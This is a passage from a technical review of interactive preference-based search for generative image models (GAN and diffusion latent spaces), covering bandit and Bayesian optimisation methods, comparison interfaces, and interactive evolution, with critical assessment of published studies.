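The win rate is also a poor measure of how much a component matters. If a component controls something the person doesn't care about, the new image wins about half the time by chance. If the person cares a lot about a component and the program has already found its best value, most changes make the face worse, so the win rate falls below half. Late in a session, the bandit may therefore pick components that don't matter over ones that do.

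A simple fix would be to compare each new face with the favourite so far and give a reward only if the new face is preferred. Participants asked for this. One found it irritating when an image they had just rejected became the next comparison. Nakashima and colleagues compared each face with the previous one because they designed the system for phones, where the screen has room for only one face at a time.

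### The simulation

Nakashima and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated person who made no mistakes. They picked ten target faces at random from the search space. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, turned each face into a vector, and the simulated person always preferred the face whose vector was more similar to the target's.

They compared the bandit with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which used one model for all the components. With 4 components, the two methods did not differ significantly. With 8, the bandit approached the target faster, and with 16 its advantage was larger.

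FaceNet similarity isn't a sum of separate functions of the components, so the result suggests that separate models can work even when the components interact somewhat. But the experimenters measured the average similarity of the images produced during the search, not that of the best image found. The bandit changes only one component from its best-known value each time, so most of its images stay near the favourite. A method that explores more widely could have a lower average and still find an equally good face. Every target also came from inside the subspace, so the simulation couldn't show what the search loses by leaving out the rest of the latent space.

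### The user study

Fourteen people aged 18 to 27, 13 of them men, took part in the user study. Each made avatars for six jobs: lawyer, teacher, sports instructor, receptionist, library staff and childcare worker. They could compare at most fifty images per job. Each participant tried all six combinations of three methods (the bandit, the single model and random codes) and two subspace sizes, one combination per job.

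The description of the study gives the sizes as 4 and 16 components, but the results mention 8. The discussion also compares 4 with 16, so 8 is probably a mistake.

Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how efficiently they had reached a preferred image. The bandit's median rating was 2 points higher than the other two methods' with 4 components, and 1 point higher in the larger subspace. The bandit with 4 components also tended to need the fewest comparisons, and participants were more likely to be satisfied with its final image than with the other two methods' images.

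That is promising but weak evidence. Each combination of method and size had only 14 sessions, and each job appeared only two or three times per combination on average. The job also seemed to matter, because participants searched more efficiently for a teacher they liked than for a member of library staff.

Random codes also satisfied some participants, which isn't surprising when many faces would be acceptable. If one face in twenty is good enough, fifty random faces have a 92% chance of including at least one. Finding an avatar for a broad job description may be too easy a task to distinguish a good search method from a poor one.

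The most common difficulty for participants was telling the images apart. With 4 components, both the bandit and the single model often produced nearly identical faces, and participants took longer to choose with either method than with random codes. One participant said it was hard to see what had changed during fine-tuning. Another wanted to adjust only the glasses, but other features kept changing instead.

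The small subspace also limited the variety of faces. Nakashima and colleagues generated random faces from subspaces of each size, and the ones with 4 components looked alike, while those with 8 and 16 were diverse. Participants who saw random codes with 4 components complained that earlier images kept coming back. Even so, some participants reported satisfying results at both sizes, including faces that differed from what they had first imagined. (Some also changed their minds during a session, which a fixed f doesn't allow for.)

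### A new subspace for every question

SwipeGANSpace searches the same subspace throughout, so it cannot find a face outside that subspace. A program can instead choose a new small subspace near the best image so far for each question. Over many questions, such a search can reach any part of the latent space.

Chong and colleagues, who searched latent spaces of around 512 dimensions, took this approach. They started from a slider method that other researchers had developed for adjusting photo settings, usually with fewer than ten numbers. In each round, the program offers several candidate images, and the person sets sliders that blend their codes. With three candidates, the new code is

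w = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + b₃w₃,

where the sliders set the weights b₁ to b₃. The person can also edit the picture directly, for example by choosing colours or marking regions to preserve or remove. The program uses the result to choose the next candidates.

Chong and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the resulting images with images from iGAN, an earlier tool for drawing with a generator. Each of the 16 pairs received 50 votes. The slider method won 14 pairs and 76% of all votes. This shows that people can find good images in a large latent space, but the editing tools gave the program much more information than choices between two pictures would.

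A person can manage only a limited number of sliders. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, found that searching two-dimensional subspaces converged much faster than searching single lines. They expected larger subspaces to become tedious, because people have to try many settings to understand what each one contains.

The choice of subspace also matters. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.04 with the direction the person wants, and the best direction within a random three-dimensional subspace reaches only about 0.08. Most random sliders would therefore barely move the image toward what the person wants.

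*Human-in-the-loop differential subspace search in high-dimensional latent space* (Chiu, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for choosing directions that visibly change the output. The method uses J(w), the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the code. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions in latent space, each with a singular value that measures how much a small step in that direction changes the picture. A small step along a direction with a singular value of 10 changes the picture 100 times as much as the same step along a direction with a singular value of 0.1.

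The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute J(w) at the current code and find its singular values.
2. Pick a direction at random, using the singular values to set the odds. The randomness keeps the search from permanently ignoring part of the space.
3. Let the person move a single slider along that direction and stop at the best image.
4. Start again from the new code, until no slider improves the image.

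Chiu and colleagues' method uses the part of the chain rule that a program can compute, and leaves the unknown gradient of g to the person. They designed it for latent spaces with a few hundred dimensions or more, though each question involves only one dimension. In simulations, it optimised artificial objectives better than the alternatives they tested, and in a user study it made exploration more efficient.

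*TexSenseGAN* (Zhang, Terui and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to vibrations that imitate the feel of materials. People used one slider to search for vibrations that matched five targets. In a test of the resulting vibrations, people identified the right one of five 58% of the time, compared with 74% for real recordings and 20% for guessing.

A slider that visibly changes the picture would help avoid the near-identical faces that annoyed SwipeGANSpace's users. But a large change isn't necessarily an important one. A brighter background can alter far more pixels than a slight smile, although the smile may matter much more to someone choosing an avatar. The method also needs the generator's derivatives, whereas principal component analysis only needs a sample of codes.

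### Named attributes and an ideal point

If the designer knows which features matter, the program can search those features directly. *PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) does this with attributes such as a face's apparent age and the angle of the head. A network trained to keep the person's identity the same converts the attribute values into a code for StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN.

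PrefGen can also use attributes described in text. It uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same space, to find the direction from a neutral expression to an angry one. The person looking for an avatar could get a "kind expression" slider in the same way, and the program could find the right setting from their comparisons.

Instead of modelling f as an arbitrary smooth function, PrefGen assumes that the person has an ideal point a*, a single best combination of attributes, and likes a face less the further it is from that point. If images v and u have attributes a_v and a_u, then

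P(v beats u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(‖a* − a_u‖² − ‖a* − a_v‖²))),

where a larger k means more reliable answers. This is the logistic choice model with f equal to −k times the squared distance from a*. The only unknowns are the coordinates of a*, so a search over age and head angle has to find just two numbers.

Multiplying out the squares gives

‖a* − a_u‖² − ‖a* − a_v‖² = 2a* · (a_v − a_u) + ‖a_u‖² − ‖a_v‖².

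The right side is zero when a* is equally far from both images. An error-free answer therefore shows which side of the halfway line (or plane, in more dimensions) the ideal point is on. PrefGen keeps a large sample of plausible ideal points and finds the direction in which they are most spread out. It places the next two images along that direction, on opposite sides of the sample's average and equally far from it. The halfway line then passes through the average, so either answer rules out a large share of the plausible points.

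Helbling and colleagues ran 20 simulated searches over age and head angle, with 30 questions each. The table shows how much of the attribute space was still closer to the target than the final estimate was, and the equivalent number of bits.

| Method | Space closer to the target | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to predict the target | 13.3% | 2.9 |
| Ideal-point model, random pairs | 5.7% | 4.1 |
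| Ideal-point model, best pair from a random list | 0.145% | 9.4 |
| Ideal-point model, pair computed directly | 0.003% | 15 |

The best version gained about half a bit of information from each answer. Choosing pairs well made a much bigger difference here than in most of the tests of acquisition functions, probably because there is so little to learn about a two-dimensional ideal point.

But all of these answers came from a simulated person who followed the ideal-point assumption and made no mistakes. When Helbling and colleagues added noise, accuracy fell gradually. However, they first adjusted k for each noise level using about 1,000 simulated examples, which a program can't collect from a new user.

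Measuring distance this way also gives every attribute the same weight. If someone cares about age but not head angle, and chooses a turned face because its age is right, the model would count that choice as evidence that they like turned heads. Most importantly, the search can't improve features nobody thought to include.

### Embeddings that predict human judgement

A program can also learn which features to use. In *Bayesian Optimization of High-dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback*, Feng and colleagues (2024) compress each output into an embedding, a short list of numbers. They design the embedding so that the program can reconstruct the output from it and use it to help predict which outputs a person will prefer. The person sees a small set of outputs and picks the best one. Feng and colleagues report that their method performs significantly better than the methods they compared it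 to.

SwipeGANSpace reduces the number of dimensions in the generator's input, while this method reduces the number in its output. The program models g using an embedding of the picture s(w), instead of modelling f from the code. Two very different codes can produce similar faces, and a model based on the codes would treat them as unrelated. With an embedding of the pictures, the person's answer about one face also helps predict the value of the other.

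Maus, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain why this can help in *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*. When an objective applies one function to the output of another, ordinary Bayesian optimisation ignores the intermediate output. Using that output can improve the search substantially, but existing methods struggle when it has many dimensions, as a picture does. Embedding it in fewer dimensions makes it small enough to model.

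The hard part is deciding which features to keep. An embedding trained only to reconstruct faces might use most of its dimensions for hair and background. Training it to predict people's choices should make it keep the features they care about, but fifty answers are very few for training a neural network, so an avatar program would probably need choices from other people too.

Researchers have also used learned spaces for choices that don't involve images. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (2026) helps people choose housing by learning their preferences in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it. The system first runs an automated interview so that it has some information about a new user to start from.

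### Subspaces for newer generators

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models and the related flow-matching models instead of StyleGAN. Principal component analysis of their starting noise wouldn't help choose which dimensions to search, because the noise varies equally in every direction.

*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) builds a subspace from a few chosen examples instead. The program takes the starting noises of, say, five images and searches only their mixtures. A plain mixture would have the wrong length, which can spoil the picture. If x₁ to x₅ are independent standard normal vectors, the program can correct this by using

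x = (a₁x₁ + … + a₅x₅) / √(a₁² + … + a₅²).

The paper shows five-dimensional subspaces of sports cars and rocking chairs from a flow-matching model. It also builds a three-dimensional subspace from three designs in a generator of 3D shapes, and measures their drag with an aerodynamics simulation. Any standard optimiser can then search the subspace. No person chose between images in these examples, but an avatar program could build a subspace the same way from five faces the user liked at the start. That subspace would be personal, whereas SwipeGANSpace uses the same components for everyone.

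*SliderSpace* (2025) returns to principal component analysis, but applies it to the pictures. It generates many images from one prompt, encodes them with CLIP, and finds the main ways they differ. It then trains a small add-on to the diffusion model for each of these differences, and each add-on works as a slider. Because the sliders are fitted to the prompt, those for a woman in her forties needn't include age. The search would then vary the slider settings and keep the starting noise fixed.

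Other methods search inside the network, as Rajagopalan and colleagues do in the attention layers of a diffusion model. Chiu and colleagues' idea may also work for diffusion models, because at some noise levels the important directions of the model's derivatives lie in small subspaces that correspond to visible features.

### How large the subspace should be

The gap between the best possible image and the one the search returns has two parts:

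f(w*) − f(w_final) = [f(w*) − f(w_sub)] + [f(w_sub) − f(w_final)],

where w_sub is the best code in the subspace. More questions can reduce the second part, but they can't change the first. A larger subspace usually makes the first part smaller and the second part larger.

The table shows the second half of the trade-off. It gives the number of levels the program could distinguish in each dimension if fifty answers carried as much information as possible and that information were divided equally among the dimensions.

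| Dimensions | Error-free answers | 90% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,800 | 100 | 5 |
| 8 | 76 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the person is right 90% of the time, a search over 4 components can distinguish at most 100 levels of each, probably far more than anyone can see. The program would spend many of its questions on invisible differences, much as SwipeGANSpace's users described. With 16 components, it can distinguish only 3 levels of each, perhaps young, middle-aged and old. Eight components would be a reasonable compromise for this person. For someone who is right 75% of the time, even 4 components allow only 5 levels each. Real searches extract less information than these limits allow, which favours somewhat smaller subspaces.

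The program can also make a small subspace more useful. SwipeGANSpace sets all the components it doesn't search to their average values, so the details they control never change. It could instead show a few varied faces first and take the unsearched components from the person's favourite. PrefGen similarly starts from an existing picture and changes only the chosen attributes. The program could also start with 4 components and add more once the person can no longer see a difference between the images.

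The right size for the subspace depends on how specific a face the person wants. Many different faces would suit a lawyer's avatar, so even a small subspace probably contains a good one. Someone trying to recreate a relative's face may find nothing close in the same subspace, however many pairs they compare.

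## Asking for more than a choice between two images

Even in a subspace of the right size, a choice between two images gives the program at most one bit. Showing more images or accepting a more detailed answer can give it more. If the person picks the best of K images, the answer carries up to log₂ K bits and implies K − 1 comparisons, because the person preferred the chosen image to each of the others. A full ranking carries up to log₂(K!) bits, because K images can be ranked in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 orders. The table gives these limits in bits.

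| Images shown | Pick the best | Pick one or more favourites | Rank them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 21.8 |

Fifty best-of-four choices carry up to 100 bits. In principle that could settle 33 numbers with 8 levels each, instead of 16.

But the person also has to look at twice as many images. Choosing between two images gives half a bit per image, as does picking the best of four, while picking the best of ten gives only a third of a bit. If each image takes the same time to judge, picking the best of a larger set saves time only by reducing the waits between questions. Ranking the same images gives more information than picking only the best one.

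### The softmax likelihood

To use these answers, the program needs a choice model for more than two images. The usual one is the softmax. If the images have values f₁ to f_K, the probability that the person picks image i is

P(i wins) = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

With only two images, v and u, dividing the top and bottom by exp(f(v)) gives

P(v beats u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(v) − f(u)))),

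which is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

Rajagopalan and colleagues derive the softmax from the same Gumbel errors as the two-image formula. If the person perceives image i with an error of δ, image j looks worse than i with probability exp(−e^−(δ + fᵢ − fⱼ)). The derivation multiplies these probabilities over all the other images and averages the product over δ. Substituting t = e^−δ turns the average into

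∫₀^∞ exp(−t Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fᵢ)) dt = 1 / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fᵢ),

which is the softmax formula. With normal errors, as in Thurstone's model, the same average has no simple formula for more than two images.

The rest of the fitting works as before. Each answer pushes the winner's value up by 1 minus its predicted probability of winning, and each loser's value down by that loser's own probability. With four equally good images, the winner gets a push of 0.75 and each loser a push of 0.25. Recording the answer as three separate comparisons would double every push and make the program overconfident, because all three wins share the winner's error.

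A ranking is a series of such choices. The person picks the best of all the images, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the softmax probabilities of these choices.

Noise reduces the benefit of larger sets. When the differences in value between images are small compared with the person's errors, the information from choosing the best of K unrelated images is proportional to (K − 1)/K. Choosing the best of four then gives only 1.5 times as much information as choosing between two, and choosing the best of ten gives 1.8 times as much. The ratio stays below 2 however many images the program shows.

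The softmax can also mislead when two of the images are nearly the same. Suppose the person likes faces A and B equally, and the program adds a near-copy of B. The softmax gives each of the three a one-third chance of being picked. Someone who sees the two versions of B as one face would still pick A half the time, and the program would score A about 0.7 higher than B. This error is most likely late in a search, when all the candidates resemble the favourite.

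### Sliders and grids

A slider lets the person choose from a continuous line of images. Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, used sliders to adjust the colours of photos and the look of computer-rendered materials, with three to seven settings at a time. The first slider joins two random codes, and each later one joins the code with the highest estimated value so far to the code with the highest expected improvement. Koyama and colleagues also suggest making the line about 25% longer, because people may avoid the ends.

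The program records only that the person preferred the chosen image to the images at the two ends of the line. It models this as a softmax choice among the three images, with every value divided by a constant, s = 0.01, so that even a small difference in value makes the choice nearly certain. In principle, the slider position also shows that the person preferred the chosen image to every other image on the line. But when Koyama and colleagues added more points from the line to the model, the search didn't improve significantly.

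In simulations with 2, 6 and 20 dimensions, the slider search generally got closer to the best code, and got there faster, than searches that used the best of two or the best of four images. Those searches often made no progress for several rounds. This may be because they kept trying codes at the edge of the space, where uncertainty is highest, while a slider that ends at the edge also includes codes from the middle.

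Koyama and colleagues repeated the comparison with crowd workers, who tried to match a reference photo by changing six colour settings. They report that the slider search converged in at most half as many tasks, and that each task took less than twice as long. By those figures, the slider search also saved time, but the researchers ran each method only three times. Their crowd system also took the median slider position from at least five workers and excluded workers who contradicted themselves when the slider was reversed, so one person choosing an avatar would give noisier answers.

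*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* extends the slider to a plane. The favourite so far is at the centre, and one axis points towards the code with the highest expected improvement. The program picks a second axis, at right angles to the first, that maximises the average expected improvement over 25 points on the plane. The person sees a 5-by-5 grid of images from the plane and clicks on the best one. The grid then zooms in around that image, to a quarter of the previous area. After four clicks, the program records that the final image beat the centre and the four corners of the plane.

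Four clicks can select any of 33 × 33 = 1,089 points in the original plane, which conveys about 10 bits of information, though many neighbouring points would look identical. In the paper's user study, five students and a researcher adjusted 12 colour settings on two photos each. They reported being satisfied in 11 of the 12 sessions, after an average of 5.4 rounds. A round took about 15 seconds, so a satisfactory photo typically took about 80 seconds. The study didn't test any other interface, so it can't show how much the grid contributed to these results.

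The same method also searched 10 latent numbers of a generator of human body shapes, which is closer to making an avatar. One user matched a character description from a novel after 7 rounds. Here the grid had only 3 by 3 images, because 25 bodies were too small to compare on a 13-inch screen. Faces would probably also be too small to compare at that size.

Grids and sliders also need a fast generator. A full round of the 5-by-5 grid needs 25 images at first and typically 16 new ones after each of the three zooms, or 73 in total. At 5 seconds per image, the person waits about 6 minutes per round. So a slow diffusion model is better suited to questions with only a few images.

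### How MultiBO chooses and changes images

Rajagopalan and colleagues designed MultiBO for this case. In each round, the person sees K new images, usually four, and picks the one closest to the picture they want. They can pick several if these seem equally good or if each gets a different part right.

For a single pick, MultiBO uses the softmax and the Laplace approximation. If the person picks a set A of images, the probability is

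P(A) = exp(sum of fᵢ over A) / ((1 + exp(f₁)) × … × (1 + exp(f_K)) − 1).

The denominator adds up the numerator for every set the person could have picked. The formula reduces to the softmax only if the person has to pick exactly one image, not whenever A contains one image, as Rajagopalan and colleagues write. For example, if the person can pick one or more of four images whose values are all 0, the softmax gives each image a probability of 1/4, while this formula gives 1/15 because there are 15 sets the person could have picked.

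A bigger problem is that the formula is equivalent to the person accepting or rejecting each image separately, with probability exp(f) / (1 + exp(f)) of accepting it, but with the case where they reject everything left out. An image's chance of acceptance then hardly depends on the other images on the screen. The model treats the picks as yes-or-no ratings against a fixed standard, so they can drift like other ratings. Someone may pick a mediocre image in the first round because the other three are worse, and ignore the same image twenty rounds later. However, the search algorithm printed in the paper records one winner per round, which the softmax handles correctly.

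Finding the K images with the highest joint expected improvement would take too much computation, so MultiBO chooses the next set in four steps:

1. Find the current best code and the code with the highest expected improvement.
2. Place K points along the line between them.
3. Calculate the slope of the estimated preference function at several places near the current best, and find the directions in which it is steepest.
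4. Keep only the most important of these directions, and shift each of the K points along them by random amounts, with larger shifts in the steeper directions.

The random shifts keep the images from becoming nearly identical when the two codes in step 1 are close. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the directions as the most visually significant, but the slopes come from the model of the person's preferences, not from the images. A direction can change the picture a lot and still get a small shift if the answers so far haven't shown that the person cares about it. Early in a session, the program may therefore neglect changes the person would like but hasn't seen.

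MultiBO changes the self-attention layers of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, rather than searching the starting noise. These layers let each part of the picture use information from the others. Every location has three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The more closely one location's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Queries and keys mainly affect the layout, while values affect colour and texture.

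MultiBO warps the grid of these vectors as if it were a photograph. It can shift, scale, rotate and shear the whole grid, then bend it smoothly around nine control points. About two dozen numbers describe each warp, and MultiBO searches over them instead of w. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same.

The warp applies only during the first fifth of the denoising steps and only in the middle and later layers. When Rajagopalan and colleagues warped the early layers, the picture lost its structure. Warping only the last few layers hardly changed the picture.

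### What MultiBO achieved in fifty rounds

In the experiments, a person steered each search towards a known target image for 50 rounds, choosing from four images each time. The table shows how close the final images came to their targets on two automatic measures. CLIP similarity compares the content of two images (higher is better), and LPIPS compares their features in a neural network (lower is better).

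| Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBO with a person | 0.936 | 0.550 |
| MultiBO with CLIP similarity to the target as scorer | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| MultiBO with LPIPS distance to the target as scorer | 0.911 | 0.592 |
| MultiBO in a 100-dimensional latent subspace | 0.801 | 0.673 |
| DEMON with LPIPS distance to the target as scorer | 0.910 | 0.591 |
| IterComp | 0.854 | 0.699 |
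| DiffusionDPO | 0.837 | 0.754 |
| Direct guidance towards the target | 0.981 | 0.196 |

DEMON adjusts the noise during generation. IterComp and DiffusionDPO are models trained on tens of thousands of general preferences, with no information about the target, so their low similarity to it is unsurprising. Direct guidance uses the target at every step, so its result shows roughly how close any method could get.

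The person even beat the automatic scorers on the scorers' own measures. Rajagopalan and colleagues take this as evidence that people notice things the measures miss. People may well do so, but that can't fully explain why a person reached a higher CLIP similarity than a search that used CLIP similarity directly and without errors. The automatic search may have got stuck, or the difference of 0.011 may be chance, since the results have no error margins.

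Thirty volunteers who hadn't steered the searches then compared the final images from eight methods and picked the two closest to each target. MultiBO with a person had an average rank of 1.31, where 3 means outside the top two. The version that used LPIPS as its scorer came next, at 2.36. Their reported win rates were 71% and 32%, but the rates for all eight methods add up to about 151%, so they can't simply be shares of first places.

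A version of DEMON that also used a person's choices did much worse, with an average rank of 2.67, and it stopped improving after about 30 rounds. The search therefore needed a manageable space and a good way to use the answers, as well as human feedback.

Optimising a score directly could also spoil the images. Two other methods, DNO and DAS, optimised a model's rating of how attractive a picture looks. Their images scored about 7.7, compared with 6.7 for MultiBO with a person, but Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the DNO and DAS images as very poor. These images also scored lower on a separate measure of image quality, at 0.45 against 0.67 for MultiBO.

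The search space seems to matter here too. When MultiBO used the aesthetic score in place of a person, the score rose to 7.2 while image quality stayed at 0.66. Warping the attention features may leave fewer ways to exploit the scorer than changing the noise freely.

### Answer format or search space

Two of the tests help separate the effect of the answers from that of the search space. One used a choice between two images instead of the best of four. The other kept the larger questions but searched a 100-dimensional subspace of the noisy latent code.

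| Answer | Search space | CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | Attention warps | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Best of two | Attention warps | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Best of four | 100-dimensional subspace | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Going back to pairs worsened MultiBO's results about as much as changing the search space did, so the gain doesn't come from the answer format alone. Rajagopalan and colleagues didn't report a search that used pairs in the latent subspace, which would show how the two effects combine.

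The test of the answer format also gave the larger sets an advantage. Both searches ran for 50 rounds, so the person saw up to 200 images when choosing from four and only 100 when choosing from two. Running the pairwise search for 100 rounds would show whether picking the best of four makes better use of the person's time or just lets them see more images.

Adding more images to each question didn't keep helping. With six images, the LPIPS distance improved only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54, and with ten it rose to 0.64, almost as high as with pairs. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people choose less reliably when they have too many options. Even a modest loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of extra images. If someone never makes a mistake with four images but picks the best of ten only 80% of the time, a choice from ten gives no more information than a choice from four.

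Fifty rounds weren't always enough, even with four images. In the harder cases, the images became about equally close to the target, and the person's choices no longer helped. Some targets may also need changes that no warp can make.

### Ratings, pairs and lists compared

MultiBO's tests show how the final image changes with the number of options, but not how long people spend on each question. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured this for six ways of answering. They wrote the paper in 2022 but only published it in 2026. The six interfaces asked people to do the following:

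- rate one result on a slider
- choose between two results, with ties allowed
- rate several results side by side
- rank several results without ties
- rank several results with ties allowed
- place several results on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which gives both their order and the distances between them

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. The analysis covered 360 people, with 30 for each combination of interface and task. Half guided a program with four settings that summarised news articles. The other half edited photos by adjusting brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint. Each person worked on three articles or three photos. The first four rounds used settings spread over the whole space. After that, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, with a limit of 20 rounds.

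In both tasks, people who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who compared two. They also spent longer on each result. In the photo task, rating one image even took longer than choosing between two. This is direct evidence for using comparisons in an avatar search, although the photos and summaries had far fewer settings than a face generator.

Lists took longer per round than pairs, but Ou and colleagues found no significant difference in the time per result. This fits the assumption that looking time grows with the number of images. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the program takes 18 seconds to compute each question and the generator takes 5 seconds per image. If the person also spends 5 seconds looking at each image, a pair takes 38 seconds and gives at most 1.6 bits a minute. Choosing the best of four takes 58 seconds and gives at most 2.1 bits a minute.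 Without the waits, both would give at most 6 bits a minute, so the advantage of showing four images comes entirely from less waiting per bit.

It is unclear whether lists also reduce the number of rounds. The paper's text reports no significant difference between pairs and lists in either task, but its table of statistics shows that people editing photos needed significantly more rounds with pairs than with tied rankings. Several other entries for photo editing exactly repeat the figures for text summaries, so the table may contain copying errors.

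The study also had only a few rounds in which a difference could appear, because the first four were the same kind of exploration for everyone and the answers could guide the search only after that. According to the fitted models, people who ranked with distances typically stopped after about 7 rounds for summaries and 9 for photos.

### Ranking with distances

Ou and colleagues recommend the last interface, in which people show both the order of the results and the distances between them. They claim it led to significantly higher utility (their term for the estimated value of the results) than every other interface in both tasks. The table shows their estimates for the other interfaces relative to this one. A negative number means ranking with distances did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

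| Interface | Measure | Text summaries | Photo editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Fitted utility | +0.229* | −0.170* |
| Ranking without ties | Fitted utility | −0.007 | −0.061* |
| Ranking with ties | Fitted utility | −0.024 | −0.062* |
| One rating | The person's own ratings | −0.078* | −0.123* |
| Several ratings | The person's own ratings | −0.042 | −0.183* |

The numbers match the claim for photo editing but contradict it for text summaries, where pairs scored significantly higher than ranking with distances and three of the other four interfaces showed no clear difference. Reversing the signs doesn't resolve the contradiction, because pairs would then score higher in photo editing.

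Other results also give little reason to prefer this interface to pairs. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces in either task. People editing photos rated their feedback as clearer when ranking with distances, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, but people working on summaries reported no such difference.

The program also made little use of the extra detail. All three ranking interfaces used the same optimiser, which fitted its model to the order of the results and discarded ties, so the distances could help only indirectly, for example by making people rank more carefully.

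*Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) describes a model that learns from which of two options a person prefers and how strongly, marked on a scale with fixed ends. In simulations, the model learned faster from these answers than from plain choices, even when the answers were noisy. But a real person might use "much better" differently at the start and end of a session, so these answers could drift as ratings do.

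### Whether the utilities can be compared

Even the result for photo editing depends on treating utilities from different models as if they had the same units. Comparisons and rankings don't determine the zero point or scale of f, so a utility of 0.5 in a model fitted to pairs needn't mean the person likes the image as much as one with a utility of 0.5 in a model fitted to rankings.

The amount of data also affects the estimates. In the worked example with two images, a second identical answer moved their values from ±0.22 to about ±0.36, although neither the images nor the person's taste had changed. A ranking of four images implies six comparisons, while a pair gives one. The best image can therefore get a higher estimated value from rankings just because they provide more evidence that it is better than the others.

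The interfaces also used different optimisers. The one for pairs fitted a single Gaussian process to the choices, while the one for rankings used two, the second fitted to the values estimated by the first. Ou and colleagues checked that all their optimisers beat random search on four test functions, which shows that each one works but not that their utilities are on the same scale.

The participants' own ratings aren't fully comparable either. Someone who puts a photo under "Excellent" gives it 100 points, but the same person might move a slider only to 85. Part of the advantage over the rating interfaces could come from these labels.

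The number of rounds, the time taken and reported satisfaction are safer to compare across interfaces because they don't depend on a fitted utility. The quality of the final images needs a separate test, in which people see the results side by side without knowing which interface produced each one. MultiBO's thirty volunteers compared optimisation methods this way, but they didn't compare images made with pairs, lists and ratings.

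## Searching without estimating the preference function

A program can also search without assigning values to images. It uses each choice only to decide which latent codes to try next, so it needs no kernel, and the person doesn't have to wait for a model to update.

### Interactive evolution

Interactive evolution works like selective breeding. The program shows a generation of images, the person selects the ones they like, and the program mixes and randomly changes their codes to make the next generation. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, applied this to generators of faces, shoes and chairs whose codes have only 20 numbers. Each generation has 20 images, and the person can select as many as they like. The program then makes the next generation in four steps:

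1. Carry over the selected codes.
2. Fill most of the remaining places by crossover. For each new code, pick two selected codes at random and take each of the 20 numbers from one or the other.
3. Add two completely random codes, so that features missing from the current images can still appear.
4. Give each carried-over or crossed code a 50% chance of mutation, which adds random noise to its numbers. The person sets the strength of the noise with a slider.

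If someone selects three faces, the next generation has those three, 15 crosses and two new faces. Crossover can combine the hair of one face with the shape of another, though the results are sometimes unexpected because the numbers in a code don't act independently. More than half of the participants in the user study selected faces that each had one feature they wanted and waited for the features to merge.

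Sixteen volunteers each tried to recreate a shoe and a face, using at least ten generations per image. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. The face task was harder in at least one way, because the generator had produced the target shoe but may not have been able to produce the target face, which was a photograph the volunteer chose.

Afterwards, the volunteers picked their favourites from a shuffled set of all the images they had selected. On average, the favourite face came 79% of the way through the search, and the favourite shoe 56%. A search that made no progress would give about 50%, so the faces were probably still improving. Many volunteers had found a good shoe within a few generations, and the later shoes looked nearly the same.

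Sometimes a volunteer's favourite face was gone by the end. The program can mutate even the selected codes, so a good face may change before the person sees it again. Volunteers asked for a way to keep their best images, which would be easy to add.

Mutation also gradually makes the codes unsuitable for the generator. At the strongest setting, one mutation doubles the variance of the numbers in a random code, which puts the code about 1.4 times as far from the origin. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that unsuitable codes explain why their images developed more flaws as the search went on.

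*Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) also adds completely random codes, partly so that people don't feel stuck after seeing similar images for several generations. But its five participants rated every image from 1 to 10 instead of selecting favourites.

### Crossing the noise of a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Crossover*, Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) breed images from a diffusion model that adds fresh noise at every step. They store this noise and the starting noise, and treat the sequence as the image's code. With 1,000 steps and images of 256 by 256 pixels, the code contains more than 65 million numbers.

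The user picks two of ten images as parents, A and B. For each new image, the program draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and blends the parents' noise at each step:

z = (sin((1 − λ)θ) z_A + sin(λθ) z_B) / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the two noise vectors. Unlike a plain average, this keeps the blended noise at the right length. The program uses blended noise in the early denoising steps and fresh noise in the rest, which acts as mutation. It blends more steps in each generation, so the images gradually stay closer to their parents.

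Kumada and colleagues acted as the users themselves. They searched for a thick, bold handwritten 5 and a cushioned L-shaped sofa, and the images mostly had the desired shape by the sixth and seventh generations. Details such as the cushions varied more than the overall shape. Each generation took 40 to 50 seconds, mainly because of the 1,000 denoising steps.

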